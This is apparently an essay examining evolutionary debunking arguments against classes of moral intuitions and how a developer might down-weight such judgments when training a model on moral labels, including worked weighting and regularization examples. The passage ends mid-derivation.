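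Suppose a dataset asks whether an 85-year-old should suffer for a murder he committed 60 years ago, given that he is harmless and nobody else will ever know. Wiegman's argument would weaken a "yes" label, because deterrence can't justify it. But few judgments about punishment rest on desert alone. Most concern ordinary cases, and Wiegman says his argument gives no additional reason to distrust retributive intuitions about when to punish in those cases.

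Discarding every judgment about desert would also remove some that the argument doesn't apply to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* includes in its definition the principle that it is wrong to punish the innocent intentionally or to punish the guilty too severely. Someone who condemns jailing an innocent man to calm a riot relies on this principle, and anger at wrongdoers doesn't explain that judgment.

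### The lower standing of animals

Most people think that human interests matter more than the similar interests of other animals. Philosophers call this view speciesism when it is based on species alone. In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet (2022) traces the belief to tribalism, the tendency to favour one's own group over outsiders.

It takes very little to trigger tribalism. In 1973 Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel told participants they were being divided into two groups at random, then asked them to share out money anonymously. Participants favoured their own group, and would even give it less if that left the other group further behind. Jaquet argues that people treat animals as another out-group. Young children in many cultures deny that humans are animals, and people feel more empathy for abused animals that are more closely related to humans. People who accept speciesist claims are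 also more likely to accept racist and sexist ones.

Jaquet gives two reasons for calling tribalism off-track. It evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth, and it has produced many beliefs we know to be false, such as racist ones. The second reason is better because it doesn't apply to every evolved tendency.

There is good evidence that people respond to species as such. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies in which 2,217 participants chose which of two individuals to help. Most chose a human over an animal even when the animal had equal or more advanced mental capacities. Participants also gave more weight to the more mentally capable individual when other things were equal. Jaquet (2025) defends the claim that people are speciesist against several philosophers who doubt it.

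It is less clear that tribalism is the cause. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) told children and adults in the United States and Spain a story in which magical snow had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less clever, then asked them which of two sinking boats to save. Children aged 6 to 10 were less likely than adults to favour the humans, including when the human and the monkey were equally clever. In earlier research that the paper describes, most children aged 5 to 9 chose to save ten dogs over one person, while most adults chose to save one person over a hundred dogs.

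The results suggest that people learn much of their speciesism later in development, though some evolved traits also appear late. Infants prefer members of their own group, so young children should show speciesism too if it were simply another case of that preference. In experiments with 3,288 participants, Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, found that people favoured humans less when asked to think emotionally than when asked to deliberate, so the preference does not look like a quick emotional reaction either.

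In earlier work, Jaquet blamed speciesism on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People who care about animals but eat them can reduce this discomfort by deciding that animals matter less. Hill and Bertrand (2020), in *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?*, reply that dissonance may only strengthen speciesism that people already have.

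Jaquet now thinks tribalism and dissonance both contribute to the belief that humans matter more than animals, and proposes subtracting what each adds to a person's confidence. If someone is 90% confident in this belief, and tribalism accounts for 25 percentage points of that and dissonance for 20, only 45% confidence is justified. This would be a convenient rule for down-weighting, but nobody has measured these contributions, and they may not be additive.

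Jaquet's conclusion that animals matter as much as humans depends on other intuitions, such as that purely biological traits are morally irrelevant and that we shouldn't mistreat peaceful, intelligent aliens. Dale and Saad add that debunking pro-human beliefs may leave a gap in our views about how humans compare with AI systems.

To find labels that depend on species alone, a developer would need cases in which everything else is equal. Suppose a dog and a man are in equally severe pain and there is only one dose of painkiller. The argument applies to a label that favours the man merely because he is human. It applies much less to a label that favours saving a man rather than a cat from a fire, because the man probably has many more years to lose and a family who would grieve for him.

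Defenders of speciesism can also say that we have special duties to our own kind. Many participants in Caviola and colleagues' research thought that members of every species should put their own species first. On this view, humans owe each other more, as relatives do, even though they aren't more valuable than other animals.

### Partiality to kin and to one's own group

The evidence that people favour their own group is much stronger than the evidence that tribalism causes speciesism. In Billig and Tajfel's experiment, members of random groups favoured each other even though the groups had no history and members gained nothing personally by it. Jaquet also cites a study in which equally good résumés got 50% more interview invitations under typically white names than under typically black names. Another study, of twelve seasons of professional basketball, found that both black and white referees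 called more fouls on players of the other race.

Most of this evidence concerns behaviour or beliefs about facts, such as who is best qualified. People rarely admit to thinking that another race matters less, so the effect on moral judgments is harder to study. But few people would defend giving someone less because an experimenter had randomly assigned them to another group. The epistemic premise is therefore about as secure as a moral premise can be, at least for groups this arbitrary.

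The debunking argument against partiality is much weaker for partiality toward family and friends. Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and many would think badly of a parent who disagreed. Jaquet considers the objection that tribalism produces these beliefs about special duties and that they are true, which would make tribalism a more reliable source of moral beliefs. He answers that tribalism evolved to help large groups of strangers cooperate, whereas belief in duties to relatives probably comes from kin altruism and belief in duties to friends from reciprocal altruism. He adds that these mechanisms also evolved, so the beliefs they produce may be unjustified too.

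These answers don't give a developer a usable boundary. If having an evolved cause is enough to debunk a belief, then special duties are debunked along with group favouritism, and probably much else. If it isn't enough, Jaquet has to rely on tribalism's bad record, but concern for relatives has a bad record too. It leads officials to give jobs to their cousins, and it leads parents to cover up their children's crimes.

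A better boundary might depend on the relationship. A daughter depends on her father, and friends have built up trust over many years. Members of a random group have no such ties. Kumar and May make a similar point about affirmative action. Treating people differently because of skin colour sounds arbitrary, but treating them differently because of a history of mistreatment doesn't, and both descriptions may fit the same policy. Likewise, "he favours his own group" and "he keeps faith with people who rely on him" may describe the same act.

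Many groups fall between a family and a random group. Citizens pay into the same welfare system, and members of a persecuted minority may have nobody else to rely on. Consider three judgments that a dataset might contain:

- A father may pay for his daughter's operation instead of two strangers' operations.
- A government may help its own poor before poorer people abroad.
- A manager may hire from his own ethnic group when other applicants are better qualified.

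A filter for judgments that favour the in-group would catch all three. Most people would want to remove only the judgment about the manager, and they disagree about the government. To separate the cases, the developer would need a view about which relationships create duties, which is largely what the moral dispute is about.

Comparing pairs of cases can help with some of these disputes. Peter Singer argued that if we must save a child drowning in front of us, we must also help starving children abroad. Kumar and May cite experiments by Jay Musen suggesting that people treat these cases differently merely because of physical distance. If distance is morally irrelevant, the two cases should get the same label. Both cases involve strangers, so the argument doesn't challenge special duties to relatives.

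### Judgments driven by disgust

Disgust probably evolved to keep people away from disease. The philosopher Daniel Kelly argues that it produces many false alarms because missing a real infection is much worse than avoiding harmless food. He thinks disgust still works this way when people feel it about moral matters, and concludes that moral beliefs driven by it are unjustified.

Early experiments seemed to show that disgust strongly influences moral judgment. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized people to feel disgust whenever they read a particular word, such as "often". These people judged misdeeds more harshly if the description contained the word, and a few even condemned a student for how he chose discussion topics. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues reported that foul smells and dirty rooms could also make people's moral judgments harsher.

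Later evidence was much weaker. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies of incidental disgust, meaning disgust from a source unrelated to the act being judged. On average it made judgments harsher by only 0.11 standard deviations, and no significant effect remained after they corrected for studies that had probably gone unpublished. Kumar and May add that incidental disgust doesn't turn approval into condemnation. It might raise an act's average rating from 5 to 15 on a 100-point scale of wrongness, which is still not very wrong.

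Incidental disgust, such as disgust at a bad smell in the room, would hardly matter in a large dataset, because its effect on a few raters would mostly disappear across thousands of cases. Disgust at the act itself is a more serious concern because many raters may share it, which would bias their labels in the same direction. The experiments with smells and hypnosis provide little evidence of how strongly disgust at the act affects judgment.

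Disgust at the act isn't clearly unreliable either. People often feel disgusted by cheating and hypocrisy, and Kumar thinks learning can adjust disgust to respond to real wrongs. Haidt's best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception and come to no harm. Many people condemn them and struggle to say why. Railton suggests these people are responding to the harm that incest usually does, which Julie and Mark escaped by luck. In a 2015 study that Kumar and May cite, most participants didn't believe such an act was harmless. So a developer who discarded labels condemning the pair as mere disgust might be discarding a reasonable judgment about risk.

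This defence is weaker where the supposed harm doesn't exist. A label that condemns two men for having sex in private would be a good candidate for debunking if the raters who chose it mainly felt disgust and gave no other reason that held up. Disgust at gay men has supported much cruelty, and people who once felt it have often lost it after getting to know gay couples. But this argument relies on the record of one kind of disgust, so it doesn't justify discarding condemnations of torture that also express disgust.

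### Insensitivity to the number of people affected

People often offer nearly the same amount of money to save lives, however many are at stake. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. A hundredfold increase in birds raised the amount by only 10%. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found a similar pattern in 2005, when people offered more to help one identified sick child than to help a group of eight.

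The usual explanation is that people imagine a single victim, such as one bird covered in oil, and answer according to how strongly they feel about it. That feeling doesn't grow much with the number of victims. If the number matters at all, a process that ignores it is off-track, because it would produce the same answer whether the problem was small or huge.

This epistemic premise is very plausible. Most people who ignore numbers in surveys don't seem to share the view of the philosopher John Taurek, who argued in 1977 that numbers shouldn't count and that someone who can save either one stranger or five might fairly toss a coin. People tended to favour the group when Kogut and Ritov let them compare it directly with the single child. Moral Machine participants, who strongly preferred to spare more lives, also saw both groups of potential victims at once.

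The causal premise has more exceptions. The economist Richard Carson reviewed surveys that ask what people would pay for public goods, and found that in most of them people offered more for larger benefits. The amounts also depend on what people can afford and how much they want to contribute, so they are a poor measure of how much people think the lives are worth.

The error also lies in how the labels relate to each other, so it is unclear which ones a developer would discard. Suppose one rater scores a well that will save 50 lives at 9 out of 10 for importance, and another gives the same score to a well that will save 5,000. Neither score is unreasonable on its own. A model trained on both may learn that the extra 4,950 lives make no difference, partly because the scale stops at 10.

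The table gives a rough rating of both premises for each class.

| Class of judgment | Process blamed | Causal premise | Epistemic premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Anger at past wrongs | Moderate: anger goes with punishment, but its evolutionary history is conjecture | Moderate for the claim that punishment is good in itself; weak for most other judgments about punishment |
| Lower standing of animals | Tribalism, perhaps with cognitive dissonance | Moderate: people respond to species, but young children do so less | Fairly strong if tribalism is the cause; weaker if humans have special duties to each other |
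| Partiality to kin and group | Tribalism; kin and reciprocal altruism | Strong for favouring one's group, though most evidence concerns behaviour; plausible for kin | Strong for arbitrary groups; disputed for nations; weak for family and friends |
| Disgust | A system for avoiding disease | Weak for incidental disgust; uncertain for disgust at the act | Strong for incidental disgust; varies with the act otherwise |
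| Insensitivity to numbers | Feelings that don't grow with the number of victims | Moderate: common when people see one number, much weaker when they compare two | Strong |

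## Whether debunking favours one ethical theory

All five classes just discussed conflict with utilitarianism. Utilitarians think punishment is worthwhile only for the good it does. They count an animal's pain as much as a similar human pain, give relatives no priority for their own sake, object to disgusting acts only when someone is worse off, and think it matters more to save more lives. A developer who down-weighted all five classes would therefore move a moral learner toward utilitarianism. Perhaps utilitarianism is close to what remains once people's errors are removed, but the debunkers may also have looked for judgments that utilitarians already rejected.

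### The argument that universal benevolence survives

Critics of utilitarianism often appeal to cases. They argue, for example, that if the theory implies that a sheriff should frame an innocent man to stop a mob from killing six others, it is false, because we know that framing him would be wrong. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) responds by asking where such intuitions come from. For most of evolutionary history, people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. Humans evolved a strong emotional response to such violence, but have not had time to evolve a similar response to killing by flipping a switch. Singer thinks this explains why Footbridge feels so different from Switch. He argues that whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago makes no moral difference.

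A deontologist might answer that pushing the man is morally different because it uses him as a means. Singer replies with a case in which the side track loops back toward the five, but a large man lying on it will stop the trolley. Diverting the trolley uses his body just as pushing does, yet most people approve of it.

Utilitarians need intuitions too, at least the intuition that five deaths are worse than one. Singer thinks this intuition has a different source, since there was no evolutionary advantage in caring about strangers merely because they were human. He suggests that it is rational, like the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick's axiom that one individual's good is no more important, "from the point of view … of the Universe", than anyone else's. He admits that it is hard even to say what it means for a moral judgment to have a rational basis.

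Sidgwick believed that reason also supports egoism, the view that each person should pursue only their own good. He could not see how to choose between egoism and universal benevolence, and called the problem the dualism of practical reason. Evolution offers a way to break the tie, according to de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. In outline:

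1. We can rely on a moral intuition if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers reach it independently, and no plausible off-track process explains it.
2. Natural selection explains why people favour themselves and their kin.
3. Selection would not have favoured universal benevolence, which leads people to help strangers at their own expense.
4. Reason can explain it instead. The ability to reason helped our ancestors survive, and creatures that can reason may grasp truths that have no survival value.
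5. So universal benevolence keeps its justification, and egoism loses it.

This argument is stronger than Singer's earlier one because it doesn't depend on brain scans or response times. It also proposes a source for the belief that survives debunking, whereas many debunking arguments only argue against the alternatives.

### Egoism, kin and competing reasons

In an article with the same title, Crisp (2025) objects that we would expect selection to produce concern for oneself and one's kin, with some bias toward oneself, rather than egoism or universal benevolence. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not give his life for one brother but would for two brothers or eight cousins. An egoist who cared nothing for his family would not give his life in any of these cases.

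In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) answer that looking after oneself normally helps a person pass on their genes, whereas making sacrifices for strangers normally doesn't. That seems right, but it shows only that egoism is closer to what selection favours than sacrifice for strangers is. They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

Singer and de Lazari-Radek sometimes treat the debunking argument as decisive. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live somewhat longer. He thought you would have sufficient reason to save yourself. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that only intuitions they have already debunked support this view. But if their argument only weakens those intuitions, they still have some weight, which may be enough to support Parfit's view in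 a case this close.

They also have to deal with partial judgments that selection doesn't explain. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, criticizes their debunking of egoism and of parts of common-sense morality. They discuss his example of the judgment that one should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small benefit to a young, fertile one, although selection would favour the opposite. They reply that this judgment follows from universal benevolence, which always prefers a larger benefit to one person over a smaller benefit to another. They then add a stranger who would benefit even more. A rule that puts the old relative ahead of the stranger can't come from universal benevolence, but they suggest that children learn such rules from parents and elders, who benefit from the rules.

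This reply turns to a new kind of explanation when natural selection no longer fits. An equally determined search might find an off-track source for universal benevolence too. For example, people who profess concern for everyone may seem more trustworthy, and a religion that preaches it may attract more converts. These explanations are guesses, as is the suggestion about parents. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that benevolence is open to debunking just as self-interest is.

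Even if the intuition survives, it supports a weaker claim than utilitarianism. Crisp thinks nobody reasonable can deny that there is a reason to produce more happiness when all else is equal. If two acts involve the same injustice but one makes people happier, we should choose that one. Deontologists can agree and still hold that rights or promises sometimes outweigh this reason. Establishing utilitarianism would also require undermining the support for every competing reason.

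### Debunking what utilitarians count as good

In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) grants the evolutionary claims for the sake of argument, but points out that universal benevolence only requires us to count everyone's good equally, without specifying what that good is. Utilitarians therefore also need beliefs about what is good or bad for someone, such as the belief that pain is bad. That belief is among the easiest to explain by natural selection, so it fails the condition in step 1 that no plausible off-track process explains it.

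De Lazari-Radek and Singer had replied that if every theory of well-being is open to debunking, none is worse off than the others. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great, then discover that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them. They shouldn't go back to their disagreement, since they no longer have a reason to think he is great. Theories of well-being also aren't equally open to debunking. Natural selection hardly explains the belief that the best life is one of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. If evolutionary influence disqualifies a belief, the theory that remains might be a utilitarianism that promotes contemplation and ignores pain.

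Kahane considers four ways to defend the belief that pain is bad, and argues that each would also rescue partiality.

| Defence of "pain is bad" | What happens to partiality |
|---|---|
| Selection doesn't explain the belief | The explanation of partiality fails too, since selection for pursuing one's own good needs some view of what that good is |
| Reason supports the belief independently | Many people say the same about special duties to their children |
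| We may assume that pain is bad when we explain why selection led us to a true belief | We may also assume that people have special duties to their children |
| There are no moral truths independent of our attitudes | An off-track origin no longer counts against partiality |

He concludes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer can have universal benevolence or the badness of pain, but not both.

Kahane rejects the claim that pain is different because we feel its badness directly. He argues that knowing what pain feels like isn't the same as knowing an objective truth about its value, and that evolution would have disposed us to believe it is bad whenever we hurt. This may not persuade everyone, since many people are surer that agony is bad than that they owe more to their own children. But then they are distinguishing the two beliefs by how certain they are of each, and the appeal to evolution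 adds nothing.

His dilemma applies to any argument that treats an evolutionary origin as enough to debunk a belief, but not to an argument against favouring one's own group on the grounds that group loyalty has produced false beliefs.

Debunkers could also tell an evolutionary story about the intuition that larger numbers matter more. Ancestors who preferred five pieces of fruit to one ate better, and those who feared five attackers more than one lived longer. People may have extended this habit to strangers' deaths. The story is speculative, but about as plausible as many that debunkers tell about deontological intuitions. Utilitarians could reply that counting had to be accurate to be useful. But that shows only that five is more than one, not that five deaths are worse than one, which Taurek denied.

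A developer who discounted every label with an evolutionary explanation might leave a moral learner with no reason to object to torture.

### Abstract and formal intuitions

In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes a different way to choose which intuitions to trust. He argues that biology, culture and emotion may distort many intuitions about particular kinds of act, and that people may arrive at broad principles by generalizing too quickly from a few typical cases. He has more confidence in formal intuitions, which constrain moral theories without calling anything good or bad. One example is transitivity, the principle that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. It is hard to see how biology, culture or emotion would have biased people toward that belief.

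Formal intuitions can still have large effects on moral theory. In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (2009), Huemer describes a machine that is torturing two people. In a version with invented numbers, Ann and Ben each have a pain level of 10. The left lever lowers Ann's pain by 2 and raises Ben's by 1, and the right lever does the reverse. Someone who thinks it wrong to harm one person for a slightly larger benefit to another must object to each pull. But pulling both levers leaves each at 9, which is better for both. So two wrong acts seem to make a permissible one, contrary to the formal intuition that they can't.

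A deontologist can answer that pulling the left lever is permissible when the right one is sure to be pulled afterwards, or that the formal intuition is mistaken. Transitivity also has critics, including the philosopher Larry Temkin. People may find it obvious because they generalize hastily from "taller than" to the similar-sounding "better than", which is the kind of error Huemer warns about.

Formal intuitions also can't supply the values that Kahane's dilemma puts in doubt. A theory on which only pain is good could satisfy all of them. In a dataset, these intuitions would serve mainly as consistency checks. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one label is wrong, but transitivity doesn't show which.

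### How a theory can enter unnoticed

Debunking arguments can implicitly favour an ethical theory, most obviously through the choice of which judgments to debunk. Kahane observes that authors' opinions about which moral views evolution can explain tend to match the views they already hold. If researchers look for off-track sources only behind judgments they reject, they will find them only there. A developer could then see many debunked deontological judgments and few utilitarian ones, and take this as evidence that utilitarian judgments are sounder.

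The choice of which features count as morally irrelevant can also determine in advance which theory is debunked. If a developer counts a feature as irrelevant whenever it makes no difference to the outcome, any experiment in which promises, consent or intentions affect people's answers will seem to debunk deontology. A follower of Taurek, who argued that the number of people saved doesn't matter in itself, could change the number of people on the track from five to fifty, find that more respondents approve of pushing the man, and report that an irrelevant feature had influenced them.

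Test cases can mislead because a theory can look more reflective when its answer is counterintuitive. In Footbridge, most people resist the utilitarian answer, so those who give it seem to have reasoned their way past a feeling. In Kant's case of a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, almost everyone feels free to lie, and it takes some commitment to principle to agree with Kant that lying is wrong even then. If psychologists had mostly used cases like Kant's, deontology might be known as the reflective theory.

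Singer treated slow approval of the push as the conclusion that reason supports, relying on a link between deliberation and utilitarian answers. Later experiments found little sign that deliberation makes people more utilitarian. Approval of the push may also measure only one part of utilitarianism, the willingness to harm one person for the greater good. The theory also requires people to care about everyone equally and to make large sacrifices themselves.

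In *"Utilitarian" judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good* (2015), Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues tested whether people who approve of sacrificing one person to save several also show impartial concern for others. In the first of four studies, people who approved of more sacrifices were also more tolerant of clear wrongdoing in business and had more psychopathic traits, at levels too mild for a diagnosis. In the second, they were more sympathetic to egoism, identified less with humanity as a whole and gave less money to charity. In the last two, approval of sacrifices had no association with typical utilitarian views about helping distant people in need or sacrificing one's own interests, even when the researchers adjusted for antisocial attitudes.

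*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), by Kahane, Everett and colleagues, introduced a questionnaire that separately measures acceptance of harming innocent people to help a greater number and impartial concern, such as the belief that people must give up a great deal to help strangers. The two scores were largely independent among members of the public. People with more empathy tended to show more impartial concern but less acceptance of harm. Among moral philosophers the two scores were closely associated, as one would expect of people who had studied a theory that combines the two attitudes.

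These findings suggest that approval of the push is a poor sign of utilitarian thinking. A developer who gave extra weight to such approvals might produce a learner that is more willing to sacrifice people but no more concerned about distant strangers. The findings aren't evidence against utilitarianism itself, which could be true even if nobody came to it naturally.

### Whether behaviour can separate biases from values

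Every selective debunking argument divides people's judgments into those that express their values and those that come from error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine this division. They describe a person with three mathematical objects:

- a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person values
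- a planner p, which turns values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases
- a policy π, which is what the person does in every situation

The planner p, the values R and the policy π fit together when p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and wants to work out R. By the first theorem, for any π and any R, some planner makes the equation true. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the values are. So every set of values is compatible with everything the person does, if we attribute the right biases to them. More data wouldn't help, because the observer in the theorem already knows the whole policy.

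Scientists usually handle this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function, and show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person values nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person values doing exactly what they do in each situation, and therefore never makes a mistake. A third is that they value the opposite and always fail to get it.

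Simplicity can't even tell a set of values from its reverse. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as if it were its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so a person who pursues R with ordinary biases behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and gets everything backwards. The second description is barely longer than the first.

The result applies to moral labels if we treat a rater's answers as her policy. Suppose a rater rejects pushing the man in Footbridge but approves of dropping him through the trapdoor. At least three explanations fit:

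- She cares only about the number of deaths, and the use of force makes her too strict about the push.
- She thinks it is wrong to use a person as a means, and the machinery makes her too lenient about the trapdoor.
- She thinks killing by force is worse, and neither answer is a mistake.

More cases could show whether she responds to force or to something else, but not whether that response is an error, because changing the account of her biases can make each explanation fit any new answer. To call one of her judgments an error, a developer needs an assumption about what people value or how they go wrong. Observation can't supply this assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

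Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is more behaviour that the developer has to interpret. If she says that force shouldn't matter, the developer still has to assume that her considered opinion reflects her values better than her first reaction did. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

The theorem implies that a model can't discover people's moral errors from their answers alone. Part of the argument about simplicity is less certain, because it requires a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that realistic accounts of human values are more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Debunking is still possible. People often agree when they judge someone irrational, so they must share some normative assumptions, and a developer can use these too. But if software sorts labels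 into values and biases, someone has built in an assumption about which are which, and that assumption may belong to one moral theory.

### Why a utilitarian result is no proof of bias

Debunkers can reply that none of this shows they are wrong. If an auditor checks a shop's receipts and finds that every mistake favours the shop, the audit may still be accurate. If the impartial view is correct and evolution made people partial, a fair review of moral judgments will find that most errors favour partiality. A rule that debunking must weaken all theories equally would depend on mistakes being evenly spread, which nobody has shown.

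Debunkers also do not always keep the theory they started with. Crisp defended a version of Sidgwick's dualism in 2006 but now has doubts about the rationality of self-interest. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants throw away value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no weight to whether a benefit goes to themselves or to someone else. The rationality of the first group seems more doubtful to him than that of the second. He also finds it less plausible than he used to that egoists have a lasting self to benefit.

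Utilitarians aren't the only ones who think people can reach some moral truths independently of their evolved biases. Mogensen lists Parfit and FitzPatrick, as well as Singer and Greene, among those who hold this view.

The reply is sound, but Crisp changed his mind more because of arguments about value and personal identity than because of arguments about evolution. He also thinks disagreement among equally well-informed philosophers is a reason to suspend judgment between the main theories. If Kahane is right that values free of evolutionary influence probably wouldn't resemble any familiar moral theory, a result that matches utilitarianism exactly is a reason to examine how the debunkers chose and tested their targets. Someone can do that without first deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

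### A neutrality test

A developer could require a debunking argument to meet three conditions before using it to change the weight of any labels:

1. **Same standard.** The developer applies the argument to every class of judgment that the suspected process influences, including classes that support the developer's own view.
2. **Separate identification.** The evidence that the process is at work doesn't consist of the verdict itself.
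3. **Accepted irrelevance.** People who agree with the targeted verdict also accept that the process, or the feature it responds to, is a bad guide in such cases.

The test can also be applied to a proposal that would hurt utilitarianism. An opponent of the theory might want to discard all approvals of pushing the man in Footbridge because approval is correlated with psychopathic traits. The opponent suspects that these approvals come from indifference to the victim.

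The proposal does well on accepted irrelevance. Utilitarians regard the man's death as a loss, so they can agree that not caring about him is a bad reason to approve of killing him.

This argument fails because it doesn't identify callousness separately from the judgment it is meant to debunk. Many people with ordinary empathy approve of pushing one person to his death because they want to save the other five, so approval doesn't show that a rater is callous. The developer could instead measure callousness with a questionnaire that contains no moral dilemmas. Even if callousness then correlated with approval across raters, that wouldn't prove that it caused a particular rater's answer. This is a reason to give callous raters' labels less weight rather than remove them.

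By the same standard, the developer must treat these raters' rejections like their approvals, both here and in every other case where indifference to a victim could affect the answer. In a hypothetical group of 100 raters, 31 approve of the push. Ten of the 100 score high on callousness, and six of those ten approve. Even discarding all ten answers would lower approval only from 31% to about 28% (25 of the remaining 90), whereas the original proposal would have reduced it to zero.

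A drawback of accepted irrelevance is that defenders of a judgment can in effect veto its removal. Retributivists don't accept that anger at wrongdoing is a bad guide to what wrongdoers deserve, so their central intuition would stay in the data even if it is mistaken. More worryingly, a committed racist may not accept that skin colour is irrelevant. A developer should remove racist labels anyway, but the reason is then that racism is wrong, which is a moral judgment the developer has to defend rather than a neutral finding about how the labels arose.

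## What down-weighting a class of judgments does to a learned model

Acting on a debunking argument that meets all three conditions can still lead to a bad result at either of two steps. The developer must first turn lower confidence in a class of judgments into a number for each training example. The model then applies what it has learned to questions that no rater considered.

### The weight that a debunking argument supports

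With the standard loss written out, the weighted sum that training minimizes is

Σᵢ wᵢ · (−log Pᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the label the person chose, so −log Pᵢ is large when the model put most of its probability on other labels. Multiplying this error by w is the same as raising Pᵢ to the power w, so a label with a weight of ¼ counts a quarter as much as a label with a weight of 1.

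To choose w, the developer has to decide how much evidence a vote provides about whether the act is wrong. The numbers in this illustration are invented. A sound judge says "wrong" with probability 0.8 if the act is wrong and 0.2 if it isn't, so one such vote multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by 4. A debunked judge says "wrong" with probability 0.9 either way, so that vote leaves the odds unchanged. The developer thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the whole class is debunked, perhaps because the causal premise has probability 0.75 and the epistemic premise has probability 0.8 if the causal one is true.

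It is tempting to set w to 0.4, the chance that the class is sound. A vote would then multiply the odds by 4^0.4, or about 1.74. But the correct calculation averages over both possibilities:

(0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.86 / 0.62 ≈ 1.39

This corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. The weight is lower than 0.4 because a debunked judge would nearly always say "wrong". If the act was equally likely to be wrong or not beforehand, one "wrong" vote raises the chance that the class is debunked from 60% to about 73%.

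### Ten votes that share one error

Now suppose that ten people judge the act and all of them say "wrong". Debunking applies to the class, so either all ten judges are sound or none of them is. The odds are multiplied by

(0.4 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.4 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.252 / 0.209 ≈ 1.21

Ten votes are weaker evidence than one. The table compares this with other ways of counting the same ten votes, starting from even odds.

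| How the developer counts ten "wrong" votes | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the act is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debunking ruled out | about 1,000,000 | almost 100% |
| Weight of 0.4 for each vote | 256 | 99.6% |
| Weight of 0.24 for each vote | about 26 | 96% |
| One shared chance that all ten are debunked | 1.21 | 55% |

The weight of 0.24 was right for a single vote, but applying it to each of ten votes assumes that their errors are independent. Adding annotators cancels out individual mistakes but not a mistake they all share.

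In this example, extra unanimous votes slightly weaken the evidence that an act is wrong. Sound judges should sometimes disagree, since each has a 20% chance of getting the case wrong, and ten of them would all condemn a wrong act only about 11% of the time. Ten debunked judges would do so about 35% of the time. Unanimity is therefore a sign of debunking, and after ten unanimous votes the chance that the class is debunked is about 91%. If nine judges say "wrong" and one disagrees, the odds that the act is wrong are multiplied by 1.46, and if two disagree, by 2.04. A developer who kept only unanimous cases to improve the data would be keeping those that provide the least evidence about right and wrong.

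That odd result depends on the debunked judges condemning acts more often than sound ones do. If they said "wrong" 80% of the time, more unanimous votes would never weaken the case, but the factor could never rise above 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A small suspicion also removes most of the value of many votes. With the original figures and only a 10% chance of debunking, ten unanimous votes multiply the odds by about 3.8, slightly less than one vote from a judge known to be sound.

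So a debunking argument doesn't support any fixed weight per example. In the illustration, the right weight is 0.24 for a single vote and about 0.013 for each of ten unanimous votes. Limiting a class's total influence on a case, however many people voted, would be more accurate. The standard loss can't impose such a limit unless the developer lowers each vote's weight as the number of votes grows.

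Collecting judgments about more cases could help more than collecting more votes on one case. If judges call five of ten different acts wrong, they are probably not saying "wrong" 90% of the time regardless of the act. But this would rule out only the crudest kind of off-track process, because the processes debunkers usually describe respond to differences between cases, such as whether the killer uses force.

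### What a model does with a gap in its data

A model can't leave a question open just because its training data lacks the relevant examples. So when a debunking argument seems strong, discarding the class of judgments it targets may be less cautious than it looks, even though the developer stops relying on judgments that may be worthless. Another invented example illustrates this.

A model predicts the probability that a person approves of an act from two features:

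P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aL + bF))

L is the number of lives saved minus the number lost, and F is 1 if the act uses direct force on someone and 0 otherwise. Training chooses their coefficients, a and b. In Switch, where L is 4 and F is 0, 80 of 100 people approve of diverting the trolley. Only 20 approve of diverting it the other way, from one person toward five, where L is −4. Setting a to 0.35 fits both approval rates. In Footbridge, where L is 4 and F is 1, only 10 of 100 people approve of the push, and setting b to −3.58 fits this rate too.

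Most training methods also include regularization, a penalty that keeps coefficients small unless the data give a reason to make them large. Suppose that the penalty on b is λb²/2, where λ sets its strength. The best value of b is the one at which

Σᵢ wᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ)Fᵢ + λb = 0

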